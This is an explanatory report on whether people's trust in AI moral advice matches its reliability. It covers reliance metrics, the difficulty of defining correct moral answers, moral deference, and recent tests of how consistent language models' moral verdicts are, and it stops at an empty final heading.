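# Does human trust in AI moral judgment match how reliable it is?

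## What it means for trust to match reliability

People bring AI systems into moral decisions in two main ways. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house, and then gets a job interview on the same day, may ask a chatbot whether breaking the promise would be wrong. A housing official with forty applicants and six flats may rank the applicants by a score a statistical model calculates from their records. The first person can ignore the chatbot's opinion, but the official's score may settle who gets a home, even though a human signs the letter. In both cases, it matters whether people rely on the system about as much as its performance warrants.

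Both systems count as "moral agents" in the minimal sense that their outputs determine or influence moral choices. This does not imply that they are conscious or can bear responsibility.

Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advisors, distinguish advisory AI, which leaves the decision to a person, from AI that acts with little or no human input. They also mention an intermediate kind, which acts unless a human overseer overrides it. The housing score is officially advisory, but when an official always follows it, it works much like the intermediate kind. People do seem to care about the difference. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 adults in the US and UK three AI advisors answering everyday moral dilemmas, then asked which one they would use for new tasks. Participants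 rejected all three in 12% of choices when they would only consult the advisor, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were imaginary, so these figures show what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a real decision.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

That gap between willingness and action is why this report distinguishes three terms. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would matter. Reliance is acting on the system's advice or output. Reliability is how often the system's judgments are right, by a stated standard and on a stated kind of case. The kind of case needs to be stated because a chatbot could do well on questions of workplace etiquette and badly on questions about end-of-life care, and a single reliability figure would not show the difference.

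The terms come from research on people who operate automated machines. Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004), which starts with accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their benefit. Engineers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. When the machine gives advice, the usual terms are over-reliance for following wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice.

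Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and used three properties to describe how well it fits what a machine can do. The main one, calibration, is how closely the level of trust matches the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones. Someone who gives every AI system six or seven out of ten for trust, whether it is poor or excellent, has low resolution even if the average is about right. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A person might reasonably trust a chatbot to list the considerations for and against breaking a promise but not to weigh them, and might want to reconsider that trust after the company replaces the underlying model.

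Lee and See write that trust can rest on a system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The housing official may be able to look up all three, but the person with the promise probably knows the chatbot's general reputation and little about its record on promises. Lee and See report that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile, and that people infer what they don't know, for instance by guessing at a system's performance from what they know of its purpose.

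### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that forms from beliefs about a system and feeds an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on a system. People may even rely on a system they don't trust, as when an official's department requires them to use its score.

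People who score higher on a measure of trust in automation can also be better at catching its failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in an experiment that Lee and See describe, measured people's general tendency to trust automation with a "complacency" scale, then had them watch for failures in an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of the failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

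Questionnaires remain the usual way to measure trust in AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications use them. They tested the most common one, a twelve-item scale from 2000 written for automation in general, on 1,485 people who had observed both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The scale's designers had treated distrust as the low end of trust, but the new data fitted better with two separate attitudes. A researcher who reverses the distrust items and averages all twelve may therefore be blending two things. Someone could, for example, trust a chatbot's knowledge and distrust the motives of the company behind it. Scharowski and colleagues also point out that distrust is sometimes the correct response. A study that counts rising trust as success will score people worse for distrusting a system that performs badly, even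 though they are right to distrust it.

### One hundred cases

Measuring behaviour avoids these problems but introduces another, as this example shows. Suppose an AI system gives advice in 100 cases, each with two options, and is right in 70. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects the advice is right exactly when the advice is wrong. Four users might respond as follows.

| User | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Right final answers (of 100) |
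|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all advice | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Follows 90% regardless | 63 | 27 | 66 |
| Follows 70% regardless | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Partly tells cases apart | 63 | 12 | 81 |

The user who follows 70% of the advice relies on the system at a rate equal to its accuracy, but does worst of the four. This user gets 49 answers right by following good advice and only 9 by rejecting bad advice. In general, if the system is right with probability *a* and the user follows a share *r* of its advice regardless of quality, the expected share of right answers is *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). For *a* = 0.7 this is 0.3 + 0.4*r*, so blindly following another 10% of the advice adds four right answers on average.

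Schoeffer and colleagues conclude in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people can become more accurate simply by following more advice, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. Higher accuracy in a trial is therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned to judge the advice.

Some people do behave like the third user. In experiments on alarms, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of people responded at a rate close to the expected share of true alarms, while about 10% responded to all or none. Matching may make sense for alarms, because responding takes effort, but it doesn't for someone who only wants the right answer in the 100 cases. Calibrated trust is therefore different from matching reliance, which is often a mistake. A user with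 perfectly calibrated trust, who puts the chance that the system is right at 70% and has nothing else to go on, should follow it every time.

We learn very little from the average rate at which a user follows a system's advice, because the user's accuracy also depends on which advice they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. The user's final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. If both rates are 70%, the range is 40% to 100%. Over 100 decisions, a user would get 40% by following all 30 pieces of wrong advice and 40 of the right ones, and 100% by following only the 70 right ones.

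To do better than someone who always follows the advice, a user must reject more wrong advice than right advice. The fourth user rejected 18 wrong pieces and 7 right ones, and so got 81 answers right instead of 70. Following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case, is called appropriate reliance. This count treats all errors as equal, but in a moral decision some may matter more than others. For example, the fourth user's 19 wrong answers about flats could all affect the families with the most urgent need.

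### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest measures use only final decisions. The fourth user followed 12 of 30 pieces of wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and rejected 7 of 70 pieces of correct advice, an under-reliance rate of 10%. We can't tell from these rates whether the advice changed the user's mind, because they count someone who would have made the same mistake alone the same way as someone the AI persuaded.

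Researchers can measure reliance by asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this two-step design in 20 of them. When a user's first answer is right and the advice is wrong, or the reverse, the user can either keep that answer or switch to the AI's, which gives four informative outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already agrees with the AI.

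Suppose the fourth user is also right in 70 cases before seeing any advice: 50 where the AI is right and 20 where it is wrong. The user and the AI then disagree in 40 cases, and we can assume the user changes an answer only when they disagree.

- In 20 of the disagreements the AI is right. The user switches in 13 and stays wrong in 7. Relative AI reliance, the share of these cases in which the user switches, is 65%.
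- In the other 20 the user is right. The user holds firm in 18 and gives way in 2. Relative self-reliance, the share in which the user holds firm, is 90%.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses these formulas. Of the 12 pieces of wrong advice that this user "followed", only 2 did any harm, because the user had already made the same mistake in the other 10 cases. Over-reliance is 40% by the first method and 10% by the second, for the same decisions. Anyone comparing two published rates needs to check which method produced each.

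Many experiments also report the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the AI's (75% here), and the switch fraction, which is how often the user changes sides after a disagreement (15 of 40). Neither depends on whether the user or the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis conclude that neither agreement rates nor trust ratings establish appropriate reliance. The better measures need an answer key, which is hard to agree on for moral questions. Raees and Papangelis observe that most of these metrics were developed around classification tasks with fixed answers.

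### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about how people treat algorithms appear to contradict each other. In the first, from *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as the later success of business students, then choose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in all five studies, but people who had watched it forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Stated confidence does not fully explain the choice, because people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most still bet on the human.

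Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference when they changed only the label on the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they believed it came from an algorithm and 30% when they believed it came from other people. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

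The two results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues note that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human. People may start out well disposed to algorithms and then judge their errors harshly. Either way, their reliance did not match reliability. A label changed how much they relied on identical advice, and seeing the model make mistakes led them to rely on it less even when it was still the better choice. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants learned the true result after each practice forecast, but a person who asks a chatbot about a promise gets no such result and may never find out whether the advice was a mistake.

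## What could count as a correct moral answer

Checking whether trust is calibrated requires counting right answers. Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting a day, but with a question about the promise to help a friend move house, somebody first has to decide what the right answer is.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a test of whether an AI system is ethical. Researchers have tried to use moral dilemmas as tests, such as whether a bystander should divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both cases weigh one life against five, and philosophers use such cases to work out what matters besides the number of lives saved. A test that marks one option as correct assumes an answer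 to the question the dilemma raises.

LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values, because that forces researchers to say whose values they mean. This allows a more modest test, in which a housing department, for example, can check whether a score follows its published priorities without settling whether those priorities are just. Each standard below likewise measures agreement with a reference point, and it is hard to know how closely that reference point matches what is morally right.

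### Experts and majorities

Expert agreement is the obvious candidate, since people use it in medicine and law. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) argue in *Artificial moral experts* that critics exaggerate how much moral philosophers disagree. Philosophers with different theories often reach the same conclusion, and some of their disputes are really about facts. Comparing an AI's answers with those of several experts could catch a system that overlooks a well-known consideration.

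It is less clear who the experts are, because there is no formal qualification in moral judgment. Psychologists have found that distorting factors affect ordinary people's moral intuitions. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes the common response that philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable, much as training does in mathematics or physics. But other people can check a mathematician's proof, and it is hard to say how they would check a moral intuition.

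A track record might help, but establishing one raises a puzzle. Howell (2012) discusses it in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, using an imaginary phone app that answers moral questions. To establish that the app has been right before, a user must be able to recognise right answers, and a user who can do that seems not to need the app. Howell replies that someone may judge well on one range of questions, establish the app's record there, and then defer to it on other questions. People also trust scientists on other people's word, without checking the record themselves.

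A majority verdict is easier to collect. In the Moral Machine experiment, for instance, people chose whether a self-driving car should harm its passengers or pedestrians, and other researchers trained models to predict the answers. Comparing advice with the majority verdict will catch advice that almost everyone would find bizarre, but not a mistake that most people make. It also treats a narrow majority the same as near-unanimity.

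### The user's own judgment

Someone who doubts that experts or majorities have special authority might prefer to measure the AI against the user's own considered judgment. This assumes that the user has a settled judgment.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should receive a scarce kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should matter, and then chose between pairs of patients while explaining their thinking. Everyone saw two of the pairs, and the group split on both, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

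Four participants changed their opinions as they talked. One began to give weight to the hours a patient could work after the transplant, as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two others changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents were important. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. Another chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

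The interviewers deliberately chose hard cases, taking the two shared pairs from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) because many people in that research had answered them differently at different times. Boerstler and colleagues repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the patients and their details appeared. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their own more common answer about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in under 2% of trials, so accidental clicks probably explain little of the difference.

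An AI that always gave a user's usual answer would still disagree with about one in seven of that user's judgments on the controversial pairs, which limits how high any AI can score when the user's judgments are the standard.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that, on average, they changed their answer to the same pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because of tiredness or inattention. A second answer may be a better standard if the person has thought again, but it is a worse one if they are tired, and a list of their choices doesn't show which happened.

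### Consistency, reasons and outcomes

Researchers can check an AI's answers for consistency without an answer key. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to choose between two patients in each of 100 pairs, then asks again with the order of the patients swapped, and the AI chooses a different patient in 20 pairs. If each pair has one right answer, exactly one of the AI's two answers for each of those 20 pairs is wrong. So at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, and at most 90% are right.

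The answers in the other 80 pairs could still all be wrong. A system that always gave the kidney to the richer patient would pass this test perfectly. Extending the test from identical cases to similar ones also requires a moral judgment about which differences matter. The interview participants disagreed about whether dependents or past crimes should matter, so they would have disagreed about which patients were alike.

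A reader can learn more from an AI's reasons than from its verdicts alone by checking whether the stated facts are true and relevant, and whether they support the conclusion. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) lists six abilities that make up understanding why a moral claim is true, including explaining the claim in one's own words, drawing the conclusion from the reasons for it, and doing the same in a similar but not identical case. Hills is writing about people, but researchers could turn several of these abilities into tests of an AI's explanations.

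But good reasons can support opposite answers. In one of the kidney pairs, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose A because of what ten more years with a parent would mean to a child, and another chose B for the extra years. A grader scoring the explanations for quality could give both full marks.

Later outcomes can expose bad predictions, such as a claim that a transplant would succeed or that a friend wouldn't mind. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest that people can identify moral experts partly by how well those who followed their advice are doing. But when one patient receives a kidney, nobody finds out how another would have fared with it, and a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance. People also have to decide which outcomes to count. A committee that considers years of life gained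 may judge a transplant differently from one that considers how many people depend on the patient.

### When the standard makes mistakes

All of these standards will sometimes be wrong, so an AI's measured score can differ from its true accuracy. Suppose an expert panel is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two options, and an AI agrees with the panel in 80. The AI could be right in anywhere from 60 cases, if it shares all 20 of the panel's mistakes, to 100, if it shares none.

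If the AI shares *x* of those mistakes, its other 80 − *x* agreements with the panel are right answers. The AI is also right in the 20 − *x* cases where the panel is wrong and the AI disagrees, because there are only two options. The AI therefore gives 100 − 2*x* right answers.

| Panel's mistakes that the AI shares | Agreements where the panel is right | AI's right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
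| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 |

If the AI's errors are independent of the panel's, an AI that is right with probability *p* has an expected rate of agreement of 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). A perfect AI would therefore score 80, and an AI that is right 90% of the time would score 74. An AI that copied the panel exactly, including its mistakes, would score 100 while being right in only 80 cases, so anyone choosing between systems by this score would prefer it to the perfect AI.

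Researchers in medicine and other sciences are familiar with the problem of measuring accuracy against a standard that itself contains errors. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, notes that expert labellers in some medical research disagree in up to 25% of cases. The size and direction of the resulting distortion depend on the kind of errors in the standard. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a test that detects 80% of infections is compared with a reference test that detects only half. If the two tests' results are correlated among infected patients, the new test can appear to detect 96%.

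Shared errors are a particular worry with chatbots, because chatbots learn from human writing and people then judge their answers. If the writers and the judges have the same moral blind spot, the judges may rate a chatbot's answers highly for reproducing it. Adding more judges won't help unless some of them lack the blind spot.

### Known answers and open-ended problems

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a broader objection to calibration. They borrow decision theory's distinction between "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible circumstances and consequences are well defined, and "large-world" problems, in which some of these are unknown and may be unknowable. They accept that trust calibration is useful in small worlds, but think researchers misapply it to large ones.

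In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but that trust did not show that distance was the wrong thing to ask about, or that waiting for the fog to clear was an option.

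They argue that calibration assumes an "oracle" that can say which outputs are correct. It also assumes a stable benchmark, yet an AI can change its user's beliefs and goals. A chatbot might persuade someone that a career matters more than a promise, and that person would then judge its advice to be right. Finally, calibration assumes that the options are fixed. The person with the promise might be able to move the interview or find the friend another helper, and a chatbot that suggested this could be more useful than one that chose correctly between the original two options.

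One possible reply is that calibration only needs a more precise definition. Benk and Sokol consider the version in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines reliance in much the same way as the switch fraction, then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and divides the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

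The fourth user in the earlier example switched to the AI's answer in 15 of 40 disagreements and got 81 answers right. The user and the AI would each get 70 right alone. If the details of each case revealed who was right, an ideal decision-maker would switch in the 20 disagreements where the AI was right and get 90, so working together could add at most 20 right answers. An ideal decision-maker limited to 15 switches would get 85. The user therefore lost five of the possible 20 by switching too rarely, a reliance loss of 25%, and another four by switching in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 20%.

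The framework also lets researchers weight errors differently, so that leaving a family in urgent need without a flat can count for more than other mistakes. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only when somebody has already settled the decision problem. Every number in the example depends on knowing who was right in each of the 40 disagreements. When the dispute is about how much urgent need should count, researchers take a side in it by choosing the weights.

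That answer is persuasive for disputes about values, but the hiking example supports it less than it first appears to. Someone could define success as arriving unhurt and score the tool by counting injuries over many hikes. The tool's problem was a badly chosen target rather than the lack of a correct answer. Many open-ended moral questions also contain smaller questions that have known answers.

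### What people can calibrate

Howell's distinctions between kinds of deference help separate these smaller questions. Someone may rely on an advisor for the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer, and researchers can check these like other factual claims. Someone may also ask how values they already hold apply to a case, as when a religious person asks a priest whether honouring one's parents permits a kind lie. The person's own judgment can then serve as the standard, although it may be unstable, as in the kidney studies. But someone who asks an advisor which values to hold has no such standard, because any answer key would already favour some values.

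Uncontroversial cases offer another way to identify correct answers. In one pair of patients that Boerstler and colleagues presented, one patient would gain twice as many years of life as the other, was healthier, and had a dependent to support. Participants chose that patient 99.7% of the time. An AI that chose the other patient would almost certainly be making a mistake. Howell's starker example is that almost everyone thinks it is wrong to torture people for fun, even though philosophers disagree about why.

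It is uncertain how well an AI's accuracy on clear moral questions predicts its accuracy on harder ones. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are clear and 40 are contested, and an AI gets 57 of the clear ones right. Its overall reliability could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on how many contested questions it gets right. People presumably ask for advice mostly about contested questions, since few need to ask whether torture is wrong. Howell's method of building up an AI's record on familiar questions and then deferring to it on unfamiliar ones works only if its performance carries over to the unfamiliar ones. Failing clear cases is strong evidence that a system is unreliable, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is reliable, because it could pass by repeating common opinion.

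Even on contested questions, an AI can make factual errors about how people disagree. In one of the shared pairs, 12 of the 20 interview participants chose patient A and 8 didn't, so a chatbot that said everyone would choose A would be wrong. Users could reasonably learn to trust a system more if it described such splits accurately, whatever they thought of its verdicts.

### Deferring to a reliable advisor

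Even if someone showed that an AI's moral judgments were reliable, many philosophers think it would be a mistake to adopt a moral view just because the AI gave it. They call adopting views this way moral deference. Hills sees nothing wrong with trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, or with weighing a friend's moral arguments, but objects to believing that eating meat is wrong only because the friend says so. That belief may be true, and may even be knowledge, but the believer doesn't understand why it is true and so is poorly prepared for the next case. Hills also argues that actions lose moral worth when they rest on moral deference. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

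Howell thinks the problem with deferring lies in the person's character. Needing to defer may show that someone lacks the right feelings, and a belief adopted by deferring may remain unconnected to their motives and other beliefs. Hills replies that such a belief can fit with a person's other beliefs and might be a first step towards virtue.

Repeated deference could also leave people with less practice at moral thinking. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, compare this to how people who rely on GPS lose their ability to navigate. They want AI advisors to help users see things for themselves, like someone who points at the window instead of saying that it is raining. Users who accept only reasons they can assess have less need to know how reliable the advisor is, but they need to be good at assessing reasons.

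Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, consider deference to language models especially inappropriate because the models produce text from statistical patterns without concern for truth. This seems a weaker objection than the others, because people can sensibly rely on a thermometer they have checked, even though it has no concern for truth either. The difficulty with moral advice is checking whether it is correct.

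*Moral Deference*, on the other hand, argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert can be admirable or even obligatory. If an official alone would be right in 70 of 100 cases and an advisor in 90, deferring would mean 20 fewer wrong decisions. When those decisions are about who gets a home, the official's moral development seems a poor reason to let other people be harmed by the extra mistakes. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if understanding is better than bare knowledge, it doesn't follow that people do better by ignoring reliable testimony.

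Hills agrees that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. One example in *Moral Testimony*, from the philosopher Karen Jones, is Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and who ought to accept the judgment of women who are better at it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often ordinary adults are in Peter's position, and how much understanding they lose by deferring.

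The argument from outcomes also requires a measure of the advisor's reliability, which agreement with an imperfect standard may not provide. The AI that agreed with the panel in 80 cases could be right in 60 or in 100. For an official who is right in 70, deferring to it could mean ten more wrong decisions or 30 fewer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, the suspicion should fade once someone shows that an AI judges better than the person asking, but showing this would require a standard of correctness that the person accepts.

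## Tests of how reliable AI moral judgments are

Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's opinion about a promise would ideally know how often it is right about promises, but most tests measure agreement with a reference answer or consistency, neither of which is a direct measure of accuracy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 evaluations of the moral abilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as a label from crowd workers or experts. In 28, they checked whether the models judged similar or repeated cases consistently.

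The results also go out of date. The newest commercial models in the tests below came out by April 2026, and later ones may do better or worse.

### Agreement with people on short cases

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 500 short questions, such as whether an action was morally wrong or an excuse was reasonable. Three human annotators had answered each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority answer 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. These three models did best on everyday wrongdoing (91% to 94%) and less well on justice (82% to 88%) and character (84% to 86%).

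These questions were probably easier than the ones people bring to a chatbot, because Machidon and colleagues chose short, clearly worded items. The items came from a public collection that dates from 2020, so the models may also have learned from some of them during training.

### The same conflict told differently

A harder test is to change how someone tells a story without changing what happened. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged every version. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. For a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions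 instead of the post. They counted a verdict as flipped if it differed from the model's verdict on the original post with the standard instructions.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same post again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that might sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The narrator's voice (plain first person or third person) | 24.3% |
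| The order of the answer (explanation before verdict) | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions (a separate system message) | 22.5% |
| The instructions (none, so the model replied freely) | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the models' judgments no more than asking again did. Changing the narrator's voice changed them much more, although two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them kept the core conflict. As with the swapped kidney patients earlier, a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once if both versions have the same right answer. In that case, the models are right at most 88% of the time across the two versions.

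The first-person rewrites, which kept the same narrator and mainly dropped the forum's own language, flipped 21.3% of verdicts. A switch to third person might justify a different verdict, because people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave things out, but that wouldn't explain these flips.

Changes in verdict after a persuasive remark are harder to interpret. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which he had done because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models switched to blaming him. The switch could be an overreaction to a few words or a sensible response to what they reveal about his attitude.

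The change from fixed verdicts to free replies matters most for ordinary users, who rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a list. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they chose from a list but in only 9.2% when they replied freely, and 21% of the free replies contained no clear verdict. The 55% figure is uncertain because another model sorted the free replies into categories. Two people who sorted 100 of these replies agreed with each other on only 66%, though they agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator. Even so, a high score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence about the advice the same model gives in conversation.

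### Paraphrases and extended reasoning

Newer models look much more consistent in a comparison from May 2026. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered with and without extended reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps first. The scenarios included ten pairs, each describing the same situation in different words. Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs.

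Madur's results are compatible with flip rates of 24% or 55%. Madur changed the wording but kept the answer format fixed, so the closest comparison is with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's trivial edits, which left 92.5% of verdicts unchanged. Madur also analysed yes-or-no judgments, which have fewer ways to flip than judgments with five categories.

Ten pairs are also too few to distinguish a steady model from a fairly unsteady one. If a model flips on each pair with probability *f*, independently of the others, its chance of being consistent on at least nine of ten is (1 − *f*)¹⁰ + 10*f*(1 − *f*)⁹. That chance is 83% for a model that flips 7.5% of the time and still 26% for one that flips 24.3% of the time.

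Extended reasoning changed few verdicts, from 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini to 9% for Qwen. Claude was barely tested, since it produced an average of only 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. These models still flipped 19.4% of verdicts, so reasoning before answering does not seem to remove the problem.

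### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Some inconsistencies are predictable. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that the models favoured doing nothing even when the question was reworded so that doing nothing had the opposite result. The researchers also found that most models tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice.

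Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, point out that the earlier work on omission bias used only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few families of models. In October 2026 they tested eight models on 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit and injured a deer. A friend will put the deer down if the driver asks in the first version, and unless the driver objects in the second. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so its answers can't reflect a settled view about what should happen to the deer.

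The share of pairs with this pattern ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, with GPT-4o mini at 45.0%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the share was 49.1% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 11.0% in the 70-billion version. Gemini's low share is partly misleading, because it answered "yes" to both questions in another 22.7% of pairs, which is just as inconsistent.

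Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which AI personas with different ethical theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios but about 17% on a random sample from the full pool, so the headline figures describe unusually hard cases. Saying "no" meant doing nothing in both versions of every pair, so a model biased toward saying "no" would get the same score as one biased toward inaction. The benchmark shows that the inconsistency persists, but not which of the two biases causes it. It also has no human comparison, so we can't use it to determine whether these models are still more biased than people.

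Wording can affect whether a model gives firm advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, on 240 high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine and law. They worded the same odds in different ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Nearly all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". The decisions were not specifically moral, but the results suggest that a high rate of changed answers can consist mostly of changes in caution, which are usually less serious than reversals.

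### Changes that ought to matter

A reliable adviser should ignore phrasing but respond to morally relevant facts. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims relatives of the decision-maker. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

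People disagree about whether family ties justify breaking a rule, so we can't count these shifts as errors, but we can compare them with how people react. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, family ties had the largest effect on people's judgments (12 points) and spelling out the consequences had the smallest (8 points). Most models reacted most to the consequences.

A model that agreed with people more often on the original scenarios did not necessarily react more like them when the scenarios changed. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the originals, while OpenHermes, a small older model, agreed on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes reacted more like people than GPT-4o mini did to changes in consequences and suffering. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the models, but they do show the risk of testing one version of a case and assuming that the model would handle a variation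 equally well.

### Training for consistency

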